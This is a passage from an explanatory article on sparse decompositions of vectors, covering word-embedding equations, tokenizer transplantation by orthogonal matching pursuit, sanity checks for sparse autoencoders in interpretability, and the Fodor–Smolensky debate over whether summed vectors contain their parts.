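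Templeton tested the equations as a replacement for the original vectors, using two penalties. He also tested the vectors obtained by computing the sums. The percentages are accuracies on word analogies ("man" is to "king" as "woman" is to what?), on judging whether film reviews are positive, and on sorting questions by the type of answer they need.

| Representation | Non-zero numbers per word | Analogies | Film reviews | Questions |
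|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fastText vectors | 300 | 88 | 85.4 | 84.2 |
| Long equations | 127 | 50 | 87.5 | 86.2 |
| Vectors rebuilt from long equations | 300 | 83 | 85.1 | 81.4 |
| Short equations | 20 | 20 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| Vectors rebuilt from short equations | 300 | 33 | 83.0 | 75.8 |

The twenty-term equations, such as the one for "reefs", lose a great deal of information. Vectors rebuilt from them solved 33% of the analogies, against 88% for the original vectors. The equations did slightly better than the original vectors at classifying film reviews, but this may be only because they give the classifier about 3,000 numbers per review instead of 300.

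People also found the ingredients easy to interpret. Templeton showed them four words with high weights on the same ingredient and one with a low weight, and asked which didn't belong. They were right 84% of the time when they saw the ingredient's name and 80% without it. When the test used the dimensions of the original vectors instead, they were right 31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This supports the dictionary's labels but doesn't test any particular equation. Templeton warns that sparse coding can give two similar vectors very different equations.

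### Borrowing weights for a new tokenizer

A decomposition can be useful even when its terms make little sense. A language model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model has one learned vector for each token. Different models use different tokenizers, which makes it harder to merge two models or have a small one draft text for a large one. Giving a model a new tokenizer means finding vectors for tokens it wasn't trained on.

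*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Goddard and Fernandes Neto, 2025) describes how to give a base model a vector for a token it lacks, without training. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) approximates the token's vector in a donor model, which already has the token, as a weighted sum of the donor's vectors for k tokens that both models have. Applying the same weights to the base model's vectors for those k tokens gives the new vector.

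With k = 8, the Chinese character for fluorine (氟) in the Qwen 2.5 model becomes

0.123 "fluoride" + 0.134 "fluor" + 0.141 "lithium" + 0.112 氧 + 0.150 弗 + 0.139 "aa" − 0.103 "ann" − 0.098 "dynam"

氧 means oxygen, and 弗 is part of the character for fluorine. "Aa", "ann" and "dynam" have no apparent connection with fluorine. All eight weights are small. If the eight vectors were perpendicular and each as long as the fluorine vector, their weighted sum would be only 36% as long as the fluorine vector it is meant to reproduce. Some of the tokens are certainly similar, so the true figure is probably higher.

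Goddard and Fernandes Neto compared OMP with two trivial alternatives. One gives every new token a vector of zeros, and the other gives every new token the average of all the base model's token vectors. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. OMP used 64 tokens per sum.

| Vectors for new tokens | Llama 3 tokens in Mistral NeMo: MMLU | Llama 3 tokens in Mistral NeMo: GSM8K | Qwen tokens in Llama 3: MMLU | NeMo tokens in Qwen: GSM8K |
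|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | 64.5 | 55.9 | 36.7 | 82.6 |
| OMP | 62.2 | 14.6 | 36.4 | 78.0 |
| Average vector | 59.4 | 5.2 | 36.4 | 79.0 |
| Zeros | 58.5 | 3.3 | 36.4 | 77.8 |

OMP was clearly the best of the three methods for putting Llama's tokens into Mistral NeMo. When Qwen's tokens went into a small Llama model, OMP scored no better on the exam than a vector of zeros, because the two models already shared nearly all the English tokens that the exam uses.

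The maths scores collapsed in the first experiment because Llama 3 has a token for every number of up to three digits, while Mistral NeMo splits numbers into single digits. OMP had to build "123" out of other tokens, and the sum didn't work as an embedding of the number. Goddard and Fernandes Neto confirmed this by moving NeMo's tokens into a Qwen model that also uses single digits, where the maths score fell by only 5.6%. They credit OMP with preserving the score, but the average vector did at least as well.

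Even where OMP performs best, the result doesn't show that it found the true ingredients. The method works because one model's vectors are roughly a rotated copy of the other's, so any weighted sum that comes close to the target in one model also comes close in the other, whether or not its words make sense. If "astrophysicist" minus a little "camera" and "astronomer" plus "physicist" both reproduce a vector in the donor model, both will reproduce its counterpart in the base model. Accuracy on the task depends on how small the residual is, and many lists of words can leave a small residual.

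### Activations, where the dictionary has to be learned

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a new vector for it, called an activation. Activations aren't sums of word vectors, and nobody has a list of the vectors they might be sums of. The usual guess, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents each feature as a direction, that it has many more features than its activations have dimensions, and that only a few features are present at a time. If so, an activation a is again a dictionary times a sparse list of weights, but now the dictionary is unknown as well as the weights.

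The main tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two parts. For an activation a, it computes

c = f(Ea + b) and then â = Dc + b′

The encoder, E and b, turns the activation into a long list of weights c, called latents. The function f sets most of them to zero, for instance by keeping only the k largest (a "TopK" SAE). The decoder multiplies c by the dictionary D to get the reconstruction â. Training adjusts all of these numbers over millions of activations to minimize

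‖a − â‖² + λ‖c‖₁

or, for a TopK SAE, just the first term. This is essentially the LASSO objective with the dictionary as an extra unknown. The main difference is that LASSO searches for the best weights for each vector, while an SAE has to produce them in a single pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an approximation to sparse coding for this reason, and points out that the encoder may not return the weights that a full search would find.

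Dictionaries of this kind are large. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 32 for every dimension of the layer's activations. With so many candidates, some will match almost anything, so comparisons with random baselines are essential.

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) reported an encouraging early result in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They applied sparse coding to the token vectors of several models and found that these needed far fewer active features than random vectors from a normal distribution. They also tested their measures on artificial data with a known number of active features. Counting the non-zero weights gave too high a number, and their better measures levelled off once the true number passed 20. Later studies used more demanding baselines.

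### SAEs trained on untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random parameters. A random copy has learned nothing, so any measure of what an SAE discovers about a model's learned features should be lower for the random copy.

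They scored the latents with a common automatic method. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. A model then judges from the description whether marked words in other passages activate the latent. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored lower. In a further control, they gave every occurrence of every token a fresh random vector, and the scores dropped almost to chance.

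The explanation is probably in the input. Even a random network treats the word "bank" much the same way each time it appears, so an SAE can find a latent that is active only on "bank", which is easy to describe. Heap and his co-authors measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models it became more spread out in later layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, the latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. The SAEs had therefore found real regularities in the text, but the score didn't distinguish these from anything the network had learned.

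### SAEs with random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, they fixed the dictionary D at its random starting values and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions E. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, the dictionary vectors could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

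Their main result is that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for descriptions of the latents, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept such as sentiment from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by changing latents.

The baselines weren't equally good, though. The fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations, a soft-frozen one 79%, and one with a completely random dictionary 58%. On fact editing, the completely random dictionary scored about 0.6 and the trained one 0.72 to 0.74. So much of the match with trained SAEs comes from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds, because a vector can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random vector has a typical cosine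 of 0.02 with any given direction, so the soft-frozen dictionary had room to learn a lot.

The result for the completely random dictionary is harder to dismiss, because it scored 0.70 at predicting concepts from one latent, the same as the trained SAE at that setting. With tens of thousands of latents to pick from, some will line up with any concept by chance.

### A test with planted features

The true components of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying positive weights. They then trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, and checked how many of the true directions each SAE recovered. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine with some dictionary vector was above 0.8.

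When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 directions, and one of them found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, every type explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

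An SAE can therefore reconstruct vectors fairly well with a dictionary that is almost entirely wrong. But the test was hard, because by Donoho and Tanner's curve, basis pursuit couldn't have decoded most of these sums of 20 exactly, even with the true dictionary. Still, TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, which shows that the data contained enough information to find the dictionary. Korznikov and his co-authors conclude that the evaluation methods are inadequate, but say this isn't a verdict against SAEs in general.

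### One-pass encoders against a full search

If an SAE fails, the problem could be its encoder or its dictionary. The two are easy to separate, because a solver such as FISTA, an iterative method for LASSO, can replace the encoder and search for the best weights for each vector using the SAE's learned dictionary.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, did this with artificial data, testing on combinations of features that were absent from training. For example, an SAE might see features 1 and 2 together in training, and 2 and 3 together, but 1 and 3 only in the test. Using FISTA with the SAE's own dictionary didn't close the gap in accuracy, but using it with the true dictionary gave near-perfect recovery at every size they tried. The directions in the learned dictionaries were substantially wrong, so no search through them could find the right features.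 Older methods that alternate between FISTA and improving the dictionary learned better dictionaries in small problems but failed in large ones.

This agrees with the planted test, in which most of the SAEs had learned the wrong directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found that, on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a full search with a learned dictionary beat TopK SAEs on all eight classification datasets they tried. Classification accuracy, like Templeton's results on film reviews, measures how useful the recovered features are.

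In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), with an unusually sparse kind of dictionary, the trained encoder and a version of OMP that picks all its entries at once agreed on about 82% of the latents for each activation. Refitting the weights, which OMP does and the encoder doesn't, reduced the relative error by 0.024 but made the computation 2.6 times slower. With an ordinary dictionary, the encoder was about 11,000 times faster than OMP.

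So the search method makes some difference to the reconstruction, but a better search can't make up for a bad dictionary. Good reconstruction isn't a reliable sign of a good dictionary either. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses matching pursuit as the encoder, restates an old result that the reconstruction gets closer, with more steps, to the part of the vector that the dictionary can express. With 73,728 dictionary vectors in 2,304 dimensions, that part is nearly always the entire vector.

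Activations could still be sparse sums, and large models have plenty of dimensions to hold them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering 100 active features out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method, and about 20,000 if each feature has to be readable with a single inner product. Donoho and Tanner's rule, which has an extra factor of 2, gives about 1,300 instead of 920. The two lower estimates are well below the 4,096 dimensions of many language models, but both assume that the right dictionary is already known.

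### Checks to ask for

Suppose someone presents a vector with an unknown origin and a list of its supposed ingredients. Four checks would make the list more believable.

The easiest check is to run the same solver, with the same list length, on a random dictionary. One way to make one is to shuffle the entries of each dictionary vector separately, which keeps its length but destroys its relations with the other words. Another is to draw random vectors with the same overall spread as the real ones, as Korznikov and his co-authors did for some of their SAEs. Random dictionaries fit better than people expect. In 300 dimensions, five vectors picked by OMP from 100,000 random ones account for about a quarter of the squared length of a random target. An equation with five real words has to do much better than that before anyone interprets the words. Another useful check is to keep the real dictionary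 and decompose random targets, to see how sensible the equations for pure noise look.

Another test is to delete one of the listed words from the dictionary and run the solver again. If the vector is a true sum of a few dozen words, the fit should get much worse, or an exact solution should need 300 words, unless the dictionary contains a near-duplicate of the deleted word. If the solver instead finds a different list that fits about as well, the deleted word was one option among several. In the toy example, deleting "astrophysicist" gives "astronomer" plus "physicist" with no loss of accuracy. Making small changes to the target or the penalty is a similar test, given Templeton's warning that similar vectors can have different equations. When the dictionary is learned, the equivalent test is to train it again from another random start and count how many vectors come back, as Arora and his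 co-authors did with their atoms. Korznikov and colleagues list several studies in which SAEs were very sensitive to the starting point.

The list needs a score for precision as well as recall. Like the 2017 experiments, the planted SAE test measured only recall, because it checked whether each true direction had a match. A dictionary with a hundred thousand entries could do well on that test even if most of its entries corresponded to nothing. We can't compute either score directly for a vector of unknown origin, but we can test the solver by adding a small amount of a known dictionary vector to the target. The solver should report that vector with about the right weight (recall) and leave the rest of the list unchanged. The words it returns for random targets give an idea of the false positives.

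The most direct check is to change a feature and observe the model's output. If an activation for "Paris" contains a feature for its country, then replacing that feature with the one from "Tokyo" should make the model say that Paris is in Japan, while still saying that people there speak French. Korznikov and colleagues used this fact-editing test, which scores both the intended change and the absence of other changes. But soft-frozen SAEs passed it as well as fully trained ones did. The test uses examples to choose which latents to swap, and with so many available, it can probably build a working edit from latents that mean little individually. A convincing intervention would fix the feature in advance, and a change of the same size in a random direction would not produce the same effect.

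## Does a summed vector contain its words?

When a decoder returns the 90 fruits that went into a sum, it is natural to say that the sum contained them. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued since the late 1980s about whether this kind of description is right. Their dispute was about connectionism, which tries to explain thought with networks of simple, connected units. Such a network often represents a thing by a pattern of activity across many units, called a distributed representation. The pattern is a list of numbers, and many connectionist models combine patterns by adding them, so the arguments also apply to sums of word vectors.

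### What a written expression has and a sum lacks

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two small machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. The other is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A&B" causes activity in a node labelled "A".

Both machines draw the inference. The marks "A&B" on the tape contain the mark "A", but the node labelled "A&B" doesn't contain the node labelled "A". Only the node's label has parts, and changing the label wouldn't change how the network runs.

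Fodor and Pylyshyn call a theory of the mind classical if it makes two claims. The first is that complex mental representations are built from parts that are themselves representations, and that their meaning depends on the parts and their arrangement. The second is that mental processes respond to this structure, as the tape machine responds to the form P&Q. They argue that only such a theory explains what they call systematicity, such as the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

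Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a representation has constituents only if its parts have meanings of their own. Spreading a representation over many units doesn't give it such parts. For example, the vector for "dog" has 300 numbers, but the 17th isn't a smaller representation from which the meaning of "dog" is built.

A sum of word vectors is a harder case, because the vectors added together do have meanings. Fodor and McLaughlin, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990), gave a stricter definition that excludes sums. They were replying to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who had proposed representing sentences as sums of vectors. Aydede's *Language of Thought* quotes their definition, under which one expression is a classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". A token is an actual occurrence of a symbol, such as a particular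 "A" in ink. For example, nobody can write "A&B" without writing an "A". The parts don't have to be side by side. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* notes that the parts of a spoken sentence follow one another in time.

Suppose the vector for "dog" is (2, 1) and the vector for "man" is (1, 2). Their sum is (3, 3), and neither vector appears in it. So even a sum of two word vectors doesn't meet the definition, and a better decoder wouldn't change that.

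Aydede takes Fodor and McLaughlin's main worry to be about causes. If the parts aren't there when the whole is, they can't cause anything, so no process can respond to them.

### Parts that someone can take out again

van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, accepts that such representations don't contain their parts, but denies that they have to. He distinguishes two ways of building a complex representation. A concatenative method, such as writing, keeps tokens of the parts in the whole. A functional method needs only general, effective and reliable processes for building the whole from its parts and for taking it apart again.

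His example is Gödel numbering, which turns a formula of logic into a single number. If the symbol for "not" has the number 3 and "P" has the number 5, then "not P" becomes

2³ × 3⁵ = 1944

Dividing 1944 by 2 as many times as possible, and then by 3, recovers the exponents 3 and 5, but neither digit appears in the numeral. Van Gelder remarks that every printed 5 has a flat top and that nothing in 1944 does.

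His other examples are neural networks, including Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory. As Aydede describes it, the network receives three patterns, for instance A, "and" and B, and compresses them into one pattern a third of their combined size. Training adjusts the network until it can reproduce the three originals from the small pattern. The small pattern can itself be one of the three inputs, so the network can encode expressions inside other expressions. Van Gelder says that careful analysis of such patterns finds nothing in them that could count as a token of the original elements, although the network recovers the elements quite reliably.

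Adding word vectors passes van Gelder's test for short sums of words from a known dictionary, because sparse regression can reliably recover the words. It fails the test for longer sums, and a better algorithm might not fix that.

### Three things "legible" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what it takes to read the words in a vector:

- **Determined.** Only one set of words could have produced the sum.
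- **Decodable.** A program that has the dictionary can find the words at a reasonable cost.
- **Used.** The system that works with the vector responds to the words, so its behaviour changes appropriately when a word changes.

A sum can determine its words without being decodable in practice. The sum of 100 unrelated words in 300 dimensions is one example. A simpler one uses single numbers instead of vectors. Suppose each of 1,000 words is assigned a random 310-digit whole number, and the numbers for 500 of the words are added up. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible sets of words but far more possible totals, so the chance that another set has the same total is less than one in a billion. Yet finding the right set is a subset-sum problem, and no known method could solve one this large in a practical amount of time.

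A sum can also be decodable when the system doesn't use all its words. For example, a dictionary might represent "astronomer" as (1, 0, 0), "physicist" as (0, 1, 0) and "camera" as (0, 0, 1), and a program might detect texts about equipment by checking whether the third number is above zero. The texts "astronomer, camera" and "physicist, camera" have the sums (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Anyone with the dictionary can recover both words from each sum, but the program gives the same result for both texts, and would for "camera" alone.

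A program can also use the words in a sum when they can't be recovered from it. For example, a 300-dimensional sum of 1,000 different word embeddings has far too many terms to decode. But if a program scores a review by taking the inner product of its sum with a fixed vector, each word still adds its own amount to the score, so replacing "superb" with "terrible" will lower it.

Van Gelder's test requires the words to be decodable, while Fodor and Pylyshyn's second claim, that processes respond to structure, requires the system to use them. Sparse recovery experiments test only whether the words can be decoded from a sum.

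### From recovery to constituents

The argument that sparse recovery shows a sum to contain its words needs three premises:

1. A decoder can recover the words from the sum.
2. The decoder finds the words in the vector, rather than supplying them itself.
3. Words that a decoder finds in this way are constituents of the vector, and can explain what a system does with it.

Premise 1 holds only for sums up to a certain length, because basis pursuit rarely recovers long ones. Fodor and McLaughlin's definition requires the parts to be present whenever the whole is, so recovering most short sums doesn't satisfy it.

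A finite tape also has a size limit, but when it is full, the symbols already on it stay readable. Adding too many words to a sum can make all of them unrecoverable. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) lists graceful saturation among the advantages of his proposal, meaning that accuracy declines gradually as structures get larger. Exact recovery by basis pursuit lacks this advantage because of its phase transition.

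The trouble with premise 2 is that the dictionary is part of the decoder, not the vector. The sum has 300 numbers, while a dictionary of 100,000 words has 30 million. Swapping the labels "dog" and "cat" in the dictionary would make the decoder return "cat" from the same sum that used to give "dog". Fodor and Pylyshyn make a similar point about the labels on a network's nodes.

Needing a dictionary to recover the words doesn't by itself rule out that a summed vector contains them, since reading text also requires knowing the language. But someone who knows no English can see that "dog" occurs in both "dog bites man" and "dog eats fish", because the same marks appear in both. The summed vectors for the two sentences have no such repeated section.

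With enough sums, though, it is sometimes possible to work out the dictionary from the vectors alone, as the TopK autoencoder did when the planted features were all equally common. So a dictionary can reflect something real about how the vectors were made. But the other types of autoencoder failed, and no type could have worked out the dictionary from a single sum.

Premise 3 holds only if a system uses whatever a decoder can recover. But a decoder is a separate program, and the network that processes the vector may contain nothing like it. Finding out what the network uses requires changing a component and checking whether the output changes as expected.

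There is a partial reply to this objection for linear processing, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. If M is any such process, then

M(dog + man) = M(dog) + M(man)

so each word contributes exactly what it would have contributed alone. This also weakens Fodor and McLaughlin's argument about causes, because "dog" makes its own difference to the result even though its vector isn't written down anywhere.

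But the equation also holds for wrong decompositions. If "astronomer" plus "physicist" equals 1.43 "astrophysicist" minus 0.2 "camera", the output is also the sum of the contributions from "astrophysicist" and "camera". We therefore can't conclude from linearity that a system responds to the words that were actually summed.

### "Dog bites man"

Even if we grant all three premises, they show only that the sum contains its words. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same plain sum, so if a system receives only the sum, its output can't depend on who bit whom. Plain addition also treats "bites man", which is a phrase in English, the same way as "dog bites", which isn't.

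Smolensky solves this by giving each role in the sentence its own vector and binding each word to its role before adding. He binds them with the tensor product, which multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. Let the agent, who does the biting, have the role vector (1, 1), and the patient, who gets bitten, have (1, −1). "Dog" and "man" are still (2, 1) and (1, 2).

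| | Dog bites man | Man bites dog |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | dog: (2, 2, 1, 1) | man: (1, 1, 2, 2) |
| Patient | man: (1, −1, 2, −2) | dog: (2, −2, 1, −1) |
| Sum | (3, 1, 3, −1) | (3, −1, 3, 1) |

The two sums are now different, and they can be decoded without sparse regression. Averaging the first two numbers and then the last two recovers the agent. For (3, 1, 3, −1) that gives (2, 1), which is "dog". Taking half the difference within each pair recovers the patient, (1, 2), which is "man". The verb would need a third role.

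A process can also respond to structure in the sum. Changing the signs of the second and fourth numbers turns (3, 1, 3, −1) into (3, −1, 3, 1), so "dog bites man" becomes "man bites dog". The same operation swaps agent and patient for any two words, just as the tape machine's rule applies to any expression of the form P&Q. The operation never produces the vector for "dog". This counts against the claim that processes can respond only to parts that are literally present, at least for simple operations like this one.

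### What binding costs

This method needs more dimensions. If words have n dimensions and roles have m, each binding has n × m. This kind of exact unbinding requires linearly independent roles, so there must be at least as many role dimensions as roles. With three roles and 300-dimensional words, a sentence vector needs 900 dimensions. Putting one sentence inside another triples that to 2,700, and a third level triples it again to 8,100.

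Those 900 numbers hold three words, while a plain sum can hold about 58 unrelated words in 600 dimensions if the vectors are random and the dictionary has 100,000 words. Most of the extra capacity goes to making unbinding easy and exact.

Some ways to bind keep the dimension at 300, such as the entry-by-entry multiplication used in hyperdimensional computing. But the dictionary then needs a separate entry for each word in each role. With three roles, 100,000 words become 300,000 entries, and basis pursuit can recover only about 22 vectors instead of about 26. The decoder then has to separate the bindings by sparse regression, or by lookup if there are only a few.

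Smolensky notes that sums are guaranteed to be distinguishable if all the vectors that might be summed are linearly independent, but that n independent vectors need at least n units, a requirement he considers demanding. For sums of at most k vectors, the uniqueness result requires only that every 2k vectors be linearly independent, so the dictionary can have far more vectors than the network has units.

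### Two sentences at once

Binding words to roles doesn't fully solve the problem. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already considered representing a belief by a set of features such as "John as agent", "loves" and "Mary as patient". They pointed out that someone who believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would have exactly the same set of features as someone who believes that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary.

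The same happens with Smolensky's sums if someone simply adds the vectors for the two sentences. He gives an equivalent example with four two-letter strings, ax, by, ay and bx. Whatever vectors represent the letters and positions,

ax + by = ay + bx

because both sides contain a and b in first place and x and y in second. It is the same kind of ambiguity as with the facts about red and green apples and leaves.

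One possible solution is a separate feature for every combination, such as "agent of a loving of Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn object that there would then be roughly as many features as sentences in the language. They cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

The tensor product works better because, as Aydede explains, it can bind the vector for a whole sentence to a role, such as "left half of a conjunction". Binding the two sentences to different roles before adding them keeps their words separate but doubles the dimension. Different roles for causes and effects would likewise distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

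Fodor and Pylyshyn say that giving features this kind of structure would be to "give up the game", because classical theories already describe that structure. They denied that a network could be an alternative to a classical system, but not that it could *implement* one.

### How much literal containment matters

The disagreement looks narrower if we change the roles in the toy example. If the agent's role is (1, 0) and the patient's is (0, 1), "dog bites man" becomes (2, 1, 1, 2). The first and third numbers are the vector for "dog", and the second and fourth are the vector for "man", so both words are now literally present. Smolensky points out that most earlier connectionist models stored structures in separate slots like these, and that such representations are special cases of the tensor product.

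The version with the roles (1, 1) and (1, −1) contains the same information. Its four numbers are sums and differences of the numbers in the slots, so simple arithmetic converts either version into the other. By Fodor and McLaughlin's definition, only the version with slots could have the words as constituents. The two versions do store the words differently, but the difference doesn't affect which sentences a system can represent or which operations it can carry out in one linear step.

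Aydede rejects the requirement of literal containment on more general grounds. He thinks a system is classical if its representations have a combinatorial structure and its processes respond to that structure. Storing the parts explicitly is one way to achieve this, and a connectionist model that achieved it another way would still have a language of thought, although an interesting new kind. Van Gelder draws the opposite conclusion from the same distinction because he thinks classical theories require explicit storage.

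Fodor and McLaughlin also appealed to what the laws of nature make necessary when they argued that Smolensky's approach couldn't explain systematicity. Hadley, a cognitive scientist, doubted that any existing connectionist system would do better if their analysis was correct. According to *On being systematically connectionist*, by 1994 no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity in a non-classical way. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor still rejected Smolensky's solution.

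Aydede points out that Fodor and McLaughlin didn't prove that processes can respond to structure only when the parts are explicitly present. He regards this as an empirical question that was still open. The sign-changing trick settles it for one operation, with role vectors chosen to make that operation easy. It doesn't show that a trained network would learn such role vectors, or could carry out long chains of these operations without errors building up.
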